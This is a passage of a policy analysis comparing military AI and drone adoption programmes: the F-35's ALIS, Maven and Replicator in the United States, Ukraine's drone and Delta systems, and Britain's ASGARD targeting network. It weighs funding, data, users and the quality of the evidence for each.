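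Neither of the first two American arrangements lasted four years, which is hardly long enough to take a few projects from trial to regular use and judge the results. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could ask GAO to assess how different reporting lines affect the department's ability to field AI. GAO could start with disputes over data. If the CDAO recorded how many datasets it asked for, how many owners refused and how often it got the data anyway, auditors could see how much authority the office really has.

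## Evidence from American programmes

Three American programmes show what happens when some parts of the system are in place and others are missing. The ALIS software manages maintenance and supply for the F-35 fighter, Maven finds objects in military imagery, and Replicator was a plan to field thousands of drones within two years. All three had powerful backers and plenty of money, but their results differed widely.

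### ALIS: good software needs good records

The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) predates the AI boom but came with similar promises. In 2002, its developers began work on a single system that would track parts, diagnose faults, manage supplies and help plan missions, so that squadrons could deploy with fewer people and less equipment. Users received the first major version in 2009. A version with everything needed to complete development testing arrived in 2018, eight years late, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020).

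Many F-35 parts have an electronic record that includes how much longer the part can safely be used. ALIS is supposed to hold a complete record for each of these parts before the aircraft flies. In June 2018, 213 of the 263 spare parts one base received came without a record. Even if mechanics fitted such a part correctly, ALIS would mark the aircraft as unfit to fly. At one base, commanders commonly let aircraft fly with more than 20 missing or incorrect records. This was a reasonable response to bad data, but crews who learn to ignore false warnings may also ignore a real one.

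Mechanics at all five bases that GAO visited kept their own records outside ALIS because they did not trust it. One base spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year on this, the full-time work of about three to six people. Another had 20 full-time "ALIS Expeditors" who tracked problems with the system. According to Air Force Times (2019), the Pentagon's chief tester similarly found that mechanics often had to enter information by hand for functions that should have been automatic.

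The F-35 programme office described what ALIS should do only in broad terms and let the main contractor, Lockheed Martin, lead its development. Nobody defined how well it should work, so testers could check only whether each version was better than the last. In 2014, GAO recommended setting performance targets. By 2019, with more than 400 aircraft delivered, the department still had not set any.

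The contractor, Lockheed Martin, also controlled much of the information, since all F-35 data passed through a central computer it owned. Squadrons could not search for solutions that others had found, so they sent each problem to the contractor, and the department paid a fee every time. One base lost 9 percent of its possible flying hours in a year while it waited for answers, mostly about faulty parts records.

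Two other bases estimated their losses from ALIS at 2 percent and 0.5 percent. These figures are too low, because they leave out the times when commanders overrode the software. But the whole fleet could fly at least one of its missions only 59.5 percent of the time, against a target of 75 percent. GAO had found that the main cause was a shortage of spare parts, so even a perfect ALIS would probably have closed only a small part of that gap.

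An early Pentagon estimate put the cost of ALIS at about $17 billion. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the programme office could not tell auditors how much it had spent.

By 2019 the programme office, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin were each working on a different redesign of ALIS, with no common strategy. The Air Force's version put software developers in direct contact with mechanics from one squadron. The Pentagon then planned a replacement, ODIN, due by 2022. *Watchdog* (2020), an article on Military.com, reported GAO's warning that it was unclear whether the department had access to the data it needed to manage the system more actively. ODIN missed its date, and the programme has replaced ALIS in stages.

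The F-35 fleet has since become less available. Aircraft could fly at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in 2021 but 44 percent in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). The programme office blames too few spare parts, slow repairs and corrosion, among other things. It also found that mechanics ordered more parts only after they ran out, instead of using the available data to predict when they would need them. The office wants an extra $13.7 billion by 2031 to fix these problems, and plans to spend about half of it on spare parts and repair materials.

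### How Maven began

The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The software picked out objects such as vehicles so that analysts could focus on the footage that mattered. Unlike many AI projects, Maven started with users whose job was already to find things in video, and with huge amounts of video to work with.

Google was one of Maven's first suppliers. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter objecting to the work, and the company decided not to renew its contract, which ended the following year. Maven continued because other companies took over, and Palantir, an American data analysis company, became the most important of them. The Pentagon had to replace a Maven supplier again in 2026, after its dispute with Anthropic.

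The name Maven now refers to two connected things. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the American government, runs a programme that uses AI to identify possible targets for people to assess. Palantir's Maven Smart System displays information from many sources on a digital map and helps staff plan and manage operations.

### What Maven's officials learned

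Maven's early contracts were vague because the department wanted the technology quickly, and NGA officials told GAO that they could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries the project depended on. If a contract requires only image recognition, a supplier can meet its terms with a model that misses half the vehicles.

The officials made several changes as they went along:

- They gave small contracts to several suppliers and tested their products before committing to larger purchases.
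- They brought computer scientists, engineers, testers and security specialists into the main decisions.
- They planned the work every week and delivered improvements to users in 90-day rounds.
- They began adding measures of model performance to later contracts, so that they could compare what suppliers delivered with what users needed.
- They studied past costs to estimate what Maven would cost to keep running.

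Data rights took longer to settle. Maven's lawyers, managers and contracting staff met for two days to work out which rights the government needed for other companies to be able to compete for the work later. Officials wrote more specific terms into later contracts, but told GAO they still needed more training on data rights.

This account comes from the officials who ran Maven, and GAO does not give figures for how much the changes improved the software. But the officials were describing their own mistakes, which makes the account more credible. It also suggests that a project can start without every part in place if someone has the time and authority to add the missing parts later.

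Maven was widely used before it had stable funding. By March 2026, every combatant command, the joint headquarters that run American operations, was using the Maven Smart System. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved only then to make it a program of record, which he said would provide "stable funding", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Until then, the money had to come from other sources. Palantir's main contract for the system had a limit of $480 million in 2024, which the department raised to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025. These figures are ceilings and exclude the cost of NGA's models and of the staff who use them.

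NATO bought its own version in March 2025 for the command that runs its military operations. NATO said the purchase took six months from setting the requirement. It could move quickly partly because American forces had already used the product for years.

### From 100 targets a day to 5,000

The best-known evidence for Maven is the NGA official's estimate, which Steckler cites, that the number of targets processed each day rose from under 100 to 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 with Claude. The figures measure how many possible targets staff could process, but not how many were real, how many a commander approved or how many the forces hit.

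The 2026 war with Iran is a rough test of how much this speed mattered. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

| Processing rate | Targets processed in 38 days | Enough for 13,000 strikes? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a day | 3,800 | No |
| 1,000 a day | 38,000 | Yes, nearly three times over |
| 5,000 a day | 190,000 | Yes, more than 14 times over |

If the official's figures are right, the first improvement could have made a large difference to the campaign. The second would have mattered much less on an average day, because aircraft, weapons and commanders' approval probably limited strikes more than processing did. It may still have helped on the busiest days, or let staff reject more of the doubtful targets. The comparison is approximate, because the forces had identified some of their targets before the war.

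Hitting more targets did not win the war. Steckler writes that the Americans and Israelis struggled to achieve good strategic or operational results with their bombing, and compares it with Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a notoriously poor measure of success. These results do not mean that Maven failed, since a targeting system cannot make up for a weak strategy.

The official's figures also leave out mistakes. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, warns that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested, and that errors can lead forces to mistake civilians for targets.

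An investigation of civilian deaths would have to establish whether Maven played any part in choosing the target, how old its information was, and what the people who approved the strike saw. An outdated map can lead to civilian deaths with or without AI. To learn whether Maven makes such mistakes more or less common, investigators would need to compare similar strikes that staff planned with and without it, because the number of targets processed doesn't measure how often mistakes happen.

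### Replicator and its deadline

In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, an initiative to field several thousand autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. The drones were meant to be cheap enough that the forces could afford to lose them, and to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Hicks also hoped the Pentagon could repeat the process with other technologies.

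By August 2025 the forces had received hundreds of drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) and several current and former officials. The exact number is classified. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative — but questions linger* (2025) cites T.S. Allen, who had run the first part of the programme until earlier that summer, as saying that thousands more were on contract and still being produced. Maher's *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (2025) gives Allen's more favourable view of the result.

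Supporters also argue that Replicator changed how the department buys drones, according to The Washington Times (2025). Their case is reasonable, because major American weapons programmes take about 12 years on average, and delivering thousands of drones in three years instead of two would still be unusually fast. But Hicks chose both the number and the deadline, and Replicator missed its target by a wide margin.

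### Why Replicator fell short

A lack of money explains only part of the shortfall. The department asked to move $300 million from other budgets for 2023 and received $200 million from Congress for 2024. Most of the drones it delivered were Switchblades, which fly to a target and explode, and cost roughly $100,000 each. Together, the two sums would have bought about 5,000 Switchblades, though the money also had to cover boats, other aircraft and software. Many of the expendable drones that Ukraine uses cost less than $1,000.

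Two officials involved in the programme told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. Hicks had avoided giving Replicator its own budget line because she wanted to move quickly without creating "new bureaucracy". The money therefore went through the army, navy and air force. They made the Replicator team use the services' existing contracts, which left the programme dependent on the slow processes Hicks had meant to avoid.

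A committee from the services chose the drones, and some of its members may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. One office then managed the Switchblade as an aircraft and another as a munition. These accounts come from only two people, who had reason to blame the bureaucracy, but the divided responsibility is familiar from other programmes.

Some of the equipment was not ready either. DroneXL (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a BlackSea boat drifted after its steering failed and that technical problems delayed the launch of an Anduril drone. American manufacturers also relied on Chinese components and had little experience of mass-producing drones. Better contracts would not have removed these limits within two years.

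The people who would use the drones got less attention. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed basic questions for Congress, such as how many people the forces would need to operate thousands of drones, how to train them and whether the services would have to reorganise. Even if Replicator had delivered every drone on time, many units would have had the same problem as the infantry battalion with drones in its store room.

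### From Replicator to a new command

Responsibility for the drones has since moved several times. The Washington Times reported that by November 2025 the Pentagon had transferred the Replicator programme from the Defense Innovation Unit to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command. A separate task force took over Replicator's second part, which covered defences against small drones.

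Defense One (2026) reported early signs that DAWG would avoid some of Replicator's problems. The group had a more permanent place in the department and focused more on the software that coordinates drones. According to the law blog Inside Government Contracts, the Pentagon also asked Congress for about $54 billion for the group in 2027, up from roughly $226 million. Hardly any organisation could hire people, write contracts and test equipment fast enough to spend a roughly 240-fold increase well in one year.

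In June 2026 Hegseth put most smaller drone programmes under a single manager, in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). He conceded that the United States had been slow to field drones in large numbers. The manager can:

- direct changes to the services' drone budgets;
- choose which offices write the contracts, and tell them to put drones first;
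- set technical standards, so that drones from different companies can work together;
- decide when a drone is ready for mass production, and stop its delivery to units;
- oversee maintenance, resupply and the analysis of training, doctrine and organisation.

This is close to a systems approach, because one official has authority over most of the parts that Replicator's managers had to negotiate for. The order also exempts drone staff from the department's hiring freezes. But it leaves out the largest weapons programmes and gives the official no say over how commanders use drones in operations.

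Hegseth tried to fill that last gap on 30 September by announcing the Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will also set up its own branch of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had already created its own, smaller autonomous warfare command in April.

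Under a memo of 30 November, the department was to issue instructions on careers in robotics by 4 December, discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December and choose a commander by 7 January 2027. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent notes that a new combatant command needs legislation. According to the memo, however, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

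Putting careers among the first tasks is a clear improvement on Replicator, which started with equipment. Other parts are less settled. The drone manager reports to the Deputy Secretary and the team building the command reports to Hegseth, so they will have to agree on who decides what the forces buy. In a June letter to the department, Senator Ruben Gallego asked whether DAWG had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm (Gallego, 2026). The new command will need such staff too, and it would be easier to include them now than after the drones arrive.

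### Does the comparison support a systems approach?

| | ALIS | Maven | Replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Many missing or incorrect parts records | Large amounts of imagery from the start | Little public information |
| Requirements | Broad, with no performance standard | Vague at first, firmer later | A number and a deadline |
| Funding | Part of the F-35 programme | Moved towards a program of record in 2026 | No budget line of its own |
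| Users | Kept separate records because they distrusted the system | Received improvements in 90-day rounds | Received drones with little guidance |
| Result | Eight years late and unreliable | In use at every combatant command | Hundreds of drones instead of thousands |
| Known cost | About $17 billion (early estimate) | Up to $1.3 billion for the main platform contract | $500 million sought or received for 2023 and 2024 |

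ALIS had money and a secure place in the budget, but bad records undermined it. Replicator had a deadline and a sponsor near the top of the department, but it lacked both control over contracts and a plan for its users. Both cases fit the claim that strength in one part of a system cannot make up for weakness in another.

Maven fits less neatly with the idea that a project needs every part in place from the beginning. It spread without firm requirements at the start and reached every combatant command before its main platform became a program of record. Its history is more consistent with the view that a few parts, such as data and users who want the tool, are essential early on, and that a ministry can add others later.

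One simpler explanation is that leaders cared more about the successful programme. However, Hicks gave Replicator a great deal of attention, so attention alone was not enough, and it may also have to last. Hicks left office in January 2025, more than halfway to the deadline, while Maven kept its supporters through several changes of leadership.

Funding alone explains little about how well the three programmes worked, since ALIS was probably the most expensive and worked badly. If Congress approves most of the new $54 billion drone budget and the forces still cannot use the drones well, that will be further evidence that more money is not the answer.

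A better explanation is that Maven had nine years to reach its present position and Replicator had two. After two years, Maven had just lost Google as a contractor, and a reviewer might well have called it a failure. But ALIS had even longer than Maven, so time helps only if managers use it to correct their mistakes.

The hardest explanation to dismiss is that Maven's technology was easier to adopt. It gave analysts a better way to do a job they already had, and it ran largely on existing computers. Replicator needed factories, batteries, operators and new tactics. Commercial AI also improved enormously during Maven's lifetime, with little help from the Pentagon. ALIS shows that software can fail too, but its task was harder than recognising vehicles in video because it had to keep accurate records for thousands of physical parts.

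This explanation overlaps with the systems claim, because a technology is easy to adopt partly because it needs few changes elsewhere. But a ministry that accepts this explanation would choose more projects like Maven, while one that takes a systems approach would also try to make projects like Replicator easier by preparing the contracts, training and supply of parts in advance.

Three programmes are too few to show which is right, especially when people identified the missing parts after seeing the results. Investigators tend to look harder for faults in a failed programme, and much of the favourable evidence on Maven comes from its own officials. The Autonomous Warfare Command could provide a better test if auditors recorded now which units have trained operators, spare batteries, working software and an agreed way of fighting with drones. In October 2027 they could check whether the units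 that had all four used their drones more than those that had only three.

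## Evidence from Ukraine and Britain

Ukraine has had a very strong reason to adopt new military technology since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. If Steckler is right that a war for survival lowers most, but not all, barriers to adoption, Ukraine's experience should show which ones remain. Britain is trying something similar in peacetime with ASGARD, an army programme that connects drones, software and weapons so that soldiers can find and strike targets faster.

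### From the front line to the workshop and back

Ukraine's most common drone is the small first-person-view (FPV) type. A pilot steers it using video from its camera and usually crashes it into a target, where it explodes. Steckler reports that Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day.

Pilots tell the makers what failed, engineers change the software or a part, and the unit tries again. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) describes how the American company Skydio learned to work this way. Skydio had designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when enemies did little jamming. In Ukraine, Russian jammers soon cut the drones off from their pilots. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to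 develop a drone that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS.

Ukrainian companies prefer small AI models, which run on cheap chips and which engineers can retrain quickly when the Russians change their camouflage. The defence ministry helps by selecting useful battlefield data and letting companies train models on it inside a protected system. It has also cut the time needed to test and approve a new drone from one or two years to as little as two weeks.

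The Ukrainian state buys drones in bulk and distributes them to units, which also buy some with their own budgets and receive others from charities. Brave1, a government body set up in 2023, gives grants to developers, helps them test their products with the forces and runs an online market where units can choose equipment. Units also earn points for strikes they can prove on video and spend them in that market. Makers therefore learn what soldiers want more quickly than they probably would through a central committee. But the points system may favour work that is easy to film, and it can widen the gap between well-equipped and poorly equipped units, because those that already have good drones can earn the points to buy more.

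Delta, the battle-management system, joins much of this together. It puts reports from drones, sensors and soldiers on a shared digital map, and one of its modules helps units plan and direct strikes. The military increasingly requires makers to connect their products to shared systems like Delta. POST, which briefs the British Parliament on science and technology, cites a Ukrainian ministry's figure of up to 2,000 successful strikes a day with Delta's support in 2025. Volunteers and military engineers began developing Delta years before the 2022 invasion, but the government approved it for use across the forces only in 2023.

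### The drone that steers its own last stretch

The best-known figure on AI in the war in Ukraine concerns a drone's final approach to its target. The pilot flies the drone into the area, finds a truck on the video feed and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the truck while another flies the drone, so the attack can continue if a jammer cuts the radio link.

CSIS estimates that this raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from around 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The estimate comes from interviews, in which several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct. However, some of the companies sell the technology, and agreement among interviewees is much weaker evidence than a trial.

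Highly skilled pilots would gain much less than beginners, since their success rate without the software is already 30 to 50 percent, according to the same CSIS report. The estimated rate with the software may also leave out drones that crash or lose their link before the pilot finds a target. If it does, and half of all drones are lost that way, the true rate would be 35 to 40 percent. A hit also does not always destroy the target, because the drone will probably strike the tank but not necessarily its weakest point.

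The guidance module is cheap enough to be worth buying even if the estimate is far too high. Steckler prices a module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, at $300 per drone. CSIS reported $50 to $100 a year earlier. The table assumes that the drone itself costs $500, which is an invented figure.

| Situation | Share that hit | Cost of drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no module | 15% | $3,333 |
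| Skilled pilot, no module | 40% | $1,250 |
| With the module, at CSIS's estimate | 75% | $1,067 |
| With the module, at half that estimate | 37.5% | $2,133 |

For an ordinary pilot, the module pays for itself once it raises the success rate from 15 to 24 percent. For a skilled pilot, it would have to raise the rate to 64 percent, so an army with many skilled pilots would have less reason to buy it.

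Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million it acquired that year and little more than a day's supply at the later rate of use. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). A rough check suggests that most drones still missed their targets that year. Even if drones had made all of Delta's 2,000 strikes on its best days, those strikes would account for only 22 percent of the 9,000 drones used daily. The check is loose because some drones are used only for surveillance and Delta also supports artillery.

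### What the war did not remove

Senior Ukrainian officials resisted some useful technology even during the war. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, told Steckler that they first dismissed FPV drones as low-tech, then resisted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable for the same reason. The second case is more telling because the officials had already seen FPV drones succeed. The cable makes the control link immune to radio jamming without any AI. Russia gained an early advantage before demand from the front overrode the officials' doubts.

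China restricts sales of important drone components to Ukraine, which has built its own factories but still needs Chinese parts.

Ukrainian drones face jamming from both sides. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and a drone that has locked on to its target from outside that range can fly through the jamming. But Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, when he commanded Ukraine's drone forces, said that Ukrainian jammers frequently disrupted Ukrainian drones too. Hundreds of systems share the same stretch of front, and somebody has to allocate their frequencies, which better guidance software does not do.

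Rapid invention has also made common standards harder to set. Drones come from factories, small workshops and 3D printers, and fitting one company's targeting kit to a new model takes several weeks to a month. Ukraine has begun to register guidance modules as standard items, so that its forces can order them in bulk and drone makers know which modules their drones have to work with.

Trained crews are the other persistent shortage. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day, but learning to launch the drone, avoid jamming and find the target still takes months. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, more than it would have needed if AI had replaced most of their skill. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* finds that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can plan its route, find a target and attack it entirely by itself, though Russia has come closest.

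### How much of this a peacetime ministry can copy

Ukraine's lower wages alone would make its prices difficult to match in the United States. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, whereas comparable American workers earn over $5,000. American rules also keep Chinese components out of weapons, and a drone maker said that this makes building in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive", though that is one company's figure and may be exaggerated.

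A ministry can buy from Ukraine instead. The Ukrainian company SkyFall, working with the British firm Skycutter, won the first round of the Pentagon's small-drone contest with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. Such purchases help with price and design, but they may also bring dependence on Chinese parts.

Ukrainian soldiers tolerate failure because their drones are cheap and the next day's fighting quickly exposes a bad one. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. A peacetime unit could keep a bad drone for years without discovering its faults, as Skydio's experience with jamming suggests. Armies can get some of that feedback from realistic tests. In 2024 the American company Shield AI flew its V-BAT drone against seven powerful jammers on a test range in Ukraine, before Ukrainian forces took it into contested territory.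 A British or American brigade could run the range test at home, and should do so before buying thousands of drones.

Ukraine's demand for speed applies to other countries more readily than its legal duties do. The law of armed conflict binds Ukraine too, and its forces still leave decisions to attack to people, but other countries add their own rules. American law requires weapons to undergo field tests under realistic combat conditions, and Britain requires risk ratings and senior approval. A ministry at peace has less justification for skipping such checks than one at war.

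A country can move with some speed even when it is not fighting for survival. SpektreWorks, an American company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a long-range attack drone called LUCAS, which was flying in combat within a year. The project had a proven design to copy, Iran's Shahed, and a small specialised company to build it. Ministries can probably repeat this for other simple weapons, but they can learn much less from it about how to connect an entire army.

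### How ASGARD works

Britain took on that harder task. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*, the Defence Secretary announced ASGARD in October 2024, the ministry awarded contracts in January 2025, and soldiers used a prototype in Estonia four months later, during the NATO exercise Hedgehog.

Armies normally pass a distant target up to a headquarters, where specialists turn their chairs towards one another to explain what is on each screen. Calibre Defence's *Project ASGARD; the British Army’s path to doubling lethality* (2025) describes how the 4th Light Brigade's prototype replaced much of this:

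1. A small drone filmed the area, and software from the company Helsing picked out a vehicle and recorded its position.
2. The software sent the position, in an open message format, to soldiers' digital maps and to a network run by software from another company, Anduril.
3. A command system the army already owned showed the target to the commander, who decided what to strike.
4. A further program handled the legal review, estimated the harm to civilians and matched the target to a weapon.
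5. The order went to the artillery or to a Helsing attack drone.

Connecting so many companies' products within four months was an achievement, and the open message format made it easier. But the brigade had new radios, bought specially for the project. Most of the army still depends on Bowman, which carries far less data, so the result in Estonia does not show that other brigades could use ASGARD with the radios they have. Calibre Defence also noted that two of the programs seemed to do much the same job, and that nobody had explained how the system would work under Russian jamming.

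The army has kept developing ASGARD. DE&S, the ministry's equipment organisation, describes the data system for soldiers on foot as the first major part to be tested and delivered. In May 2026 a headquarters in a London Underground station used ASGARD to direct units in Estonia. Szondy (2026) reports in *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* that the army linked two ground robots to the system for the first time in autumn 2026, during an exercise in Kenya.

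### What the army claims

General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, made most of the claims for ASGARD. The later claims come from InternetUA's *Танк проти коня* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Business Insider report. West's *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network* (2026) attributes the claim about robots to their maker, ARX Robotics.

| Claim | Source | Evidence that would test it |
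|---|---|---|
| Finding, deciding and striking takes minutes instead of hours (July 2025) | General Walker | Times for each step, with and without ASGARD |
| Planning for a corps, a force of tens of thousands, takes one hour instead of 72 (June 2026) | General Walker | Umpires' scores for both sets of plans |
| A corps will be able to hit ten times as many targets a day (June 2026) | General Walker | An exercise with realistic stocks of weapons |
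| A ground robot makes the process from detection to strike ten times faster (November 2026) | ARX Robotics | The starting time and the number of trials |

These claims are plausible, since software can pass on a position far faster than a person can retype it. But the army needs more than speed. Walker joked that he did not know what planners would do with the other 71 hours. They could use some of them to compare alternatives and look for mistakes. The army would then have to report a smaller time saving, but the plan might be better.

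Walker also said that only the supply of munitions now limits the number of targets. That is a severe limit for a British corps. A corps with 600 long-range missiles, an invented number, could fire 20 a day for a month, but if ASGARD let it fire 200 a day, they would last three days. Choosing the best 20 targets might then be worth more than finding 200, and no published claim about ASGARD includes a measure of how well it chooses. Calibre Defence made a similar criticism in 2025, when it saw no sign that the project had dealt with the army's shortage of weapons.

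### The suppliers

In January 2026, the ministry named 26 suppliers that can compete for work over four years under ASGARD's £900 million framework, Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* lists newer defence companies such as Anduril and Helsing alongside QinetiQ, BT and Deloitte. The framework has five parts: data integration, accelerators, applications, storage and computing near the front, and services.

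The average share would be about £35 million per company, or under £9 million a year, but it is unclear how much each will receive. The framework concentrates on software that helps people make decisions. Radios, drones and missiles need other contracts, so the ministry could spend all £900 million well and still have a corps that cannot hit the targets it finds.

The ministry's figure of more than £1 billion is for the Digital Targeting Web, which covers all the armed forces. Press reports sometimes give it as the budget for ASGARD, which is the army's part of the web.

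### What independent researchers have found

Outside assessments mostly cover that wider web. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* found in 2025 that the web had no clear measures of success. The command in charge could coordinate the army, navy and air force but had little power to compel them. Its teams would have no dedicated money until 2027, the year the web was due, and this delay favoured large companies that could afford to wait. RUSI's later study, *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (November 2026), is more favourable. It finds strong foundations but also gaps in implementation, and recommends giving the leaders more authority, publishing technical standards and testing at a realistic scale.

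The ministry promised a first version in 2026. It accepted a recommendation to deliver the web in 2027, but in January 2026 a minister told the UK Parliament that there would be no target date for full implementation. Having no date is reasonable because the web is supposed to keep changing, but it makes failure hard to identify. Other European forces have similar difficulties. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (August 2026) describes seamlessly connecting any sensor to any weapon as still more a vision than a reality, and stresses procedures and delegation of authority as well as technology.

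Nobody has published an independent trial of ASGARD that compares similar units with and without it. Its effect on civilians is also unproven. The prototype included a legal review, but the army's headline times do not show how long the reviewer had or how often they stopped a strike.

### Ukraine and ASGARD compared

| | Ukraine | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Approval for a new drone in as little as two weeks | Four months from contracts to prototype, with updates every 8 to 12 weeks by the army's account |
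| Scale | About 9,000 drones a day, and up to 2,000 strikes a day with Delta's support | A brigade in Estonia, a headquarters exercise in London and two robots in Kenya |
| Cost | $300 for a guidance module | Up to £900 million for software and services over four years |
| Evidence | Daily use in combat, but figures from officials, soldiers and makers | Exercises, with figures from the army and a supplier |

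The costs are not directly comparable, because one is the price of a part and the other is the ceiling for a large programme. ASGARD is better compared with Delta than with any drone. Delta took years to spread, so ASGARD has moved quickly by comparison.

The evidence from Ukraine is stronger on whether soldiers will use a tool than on how much it helps. Soldiers can abandon a tool that works poorly, but nobody runs controlled trials at the front. Britain could run such a trial during the NATO exercise Steadfast Defender 2027, which RUSI expected to determine whether the wider web counts as a success. The army could compare two similar brigades, only one with ASGARD. Both would have ordinary radios and limited missiles, and would face an opponent free to jam them.
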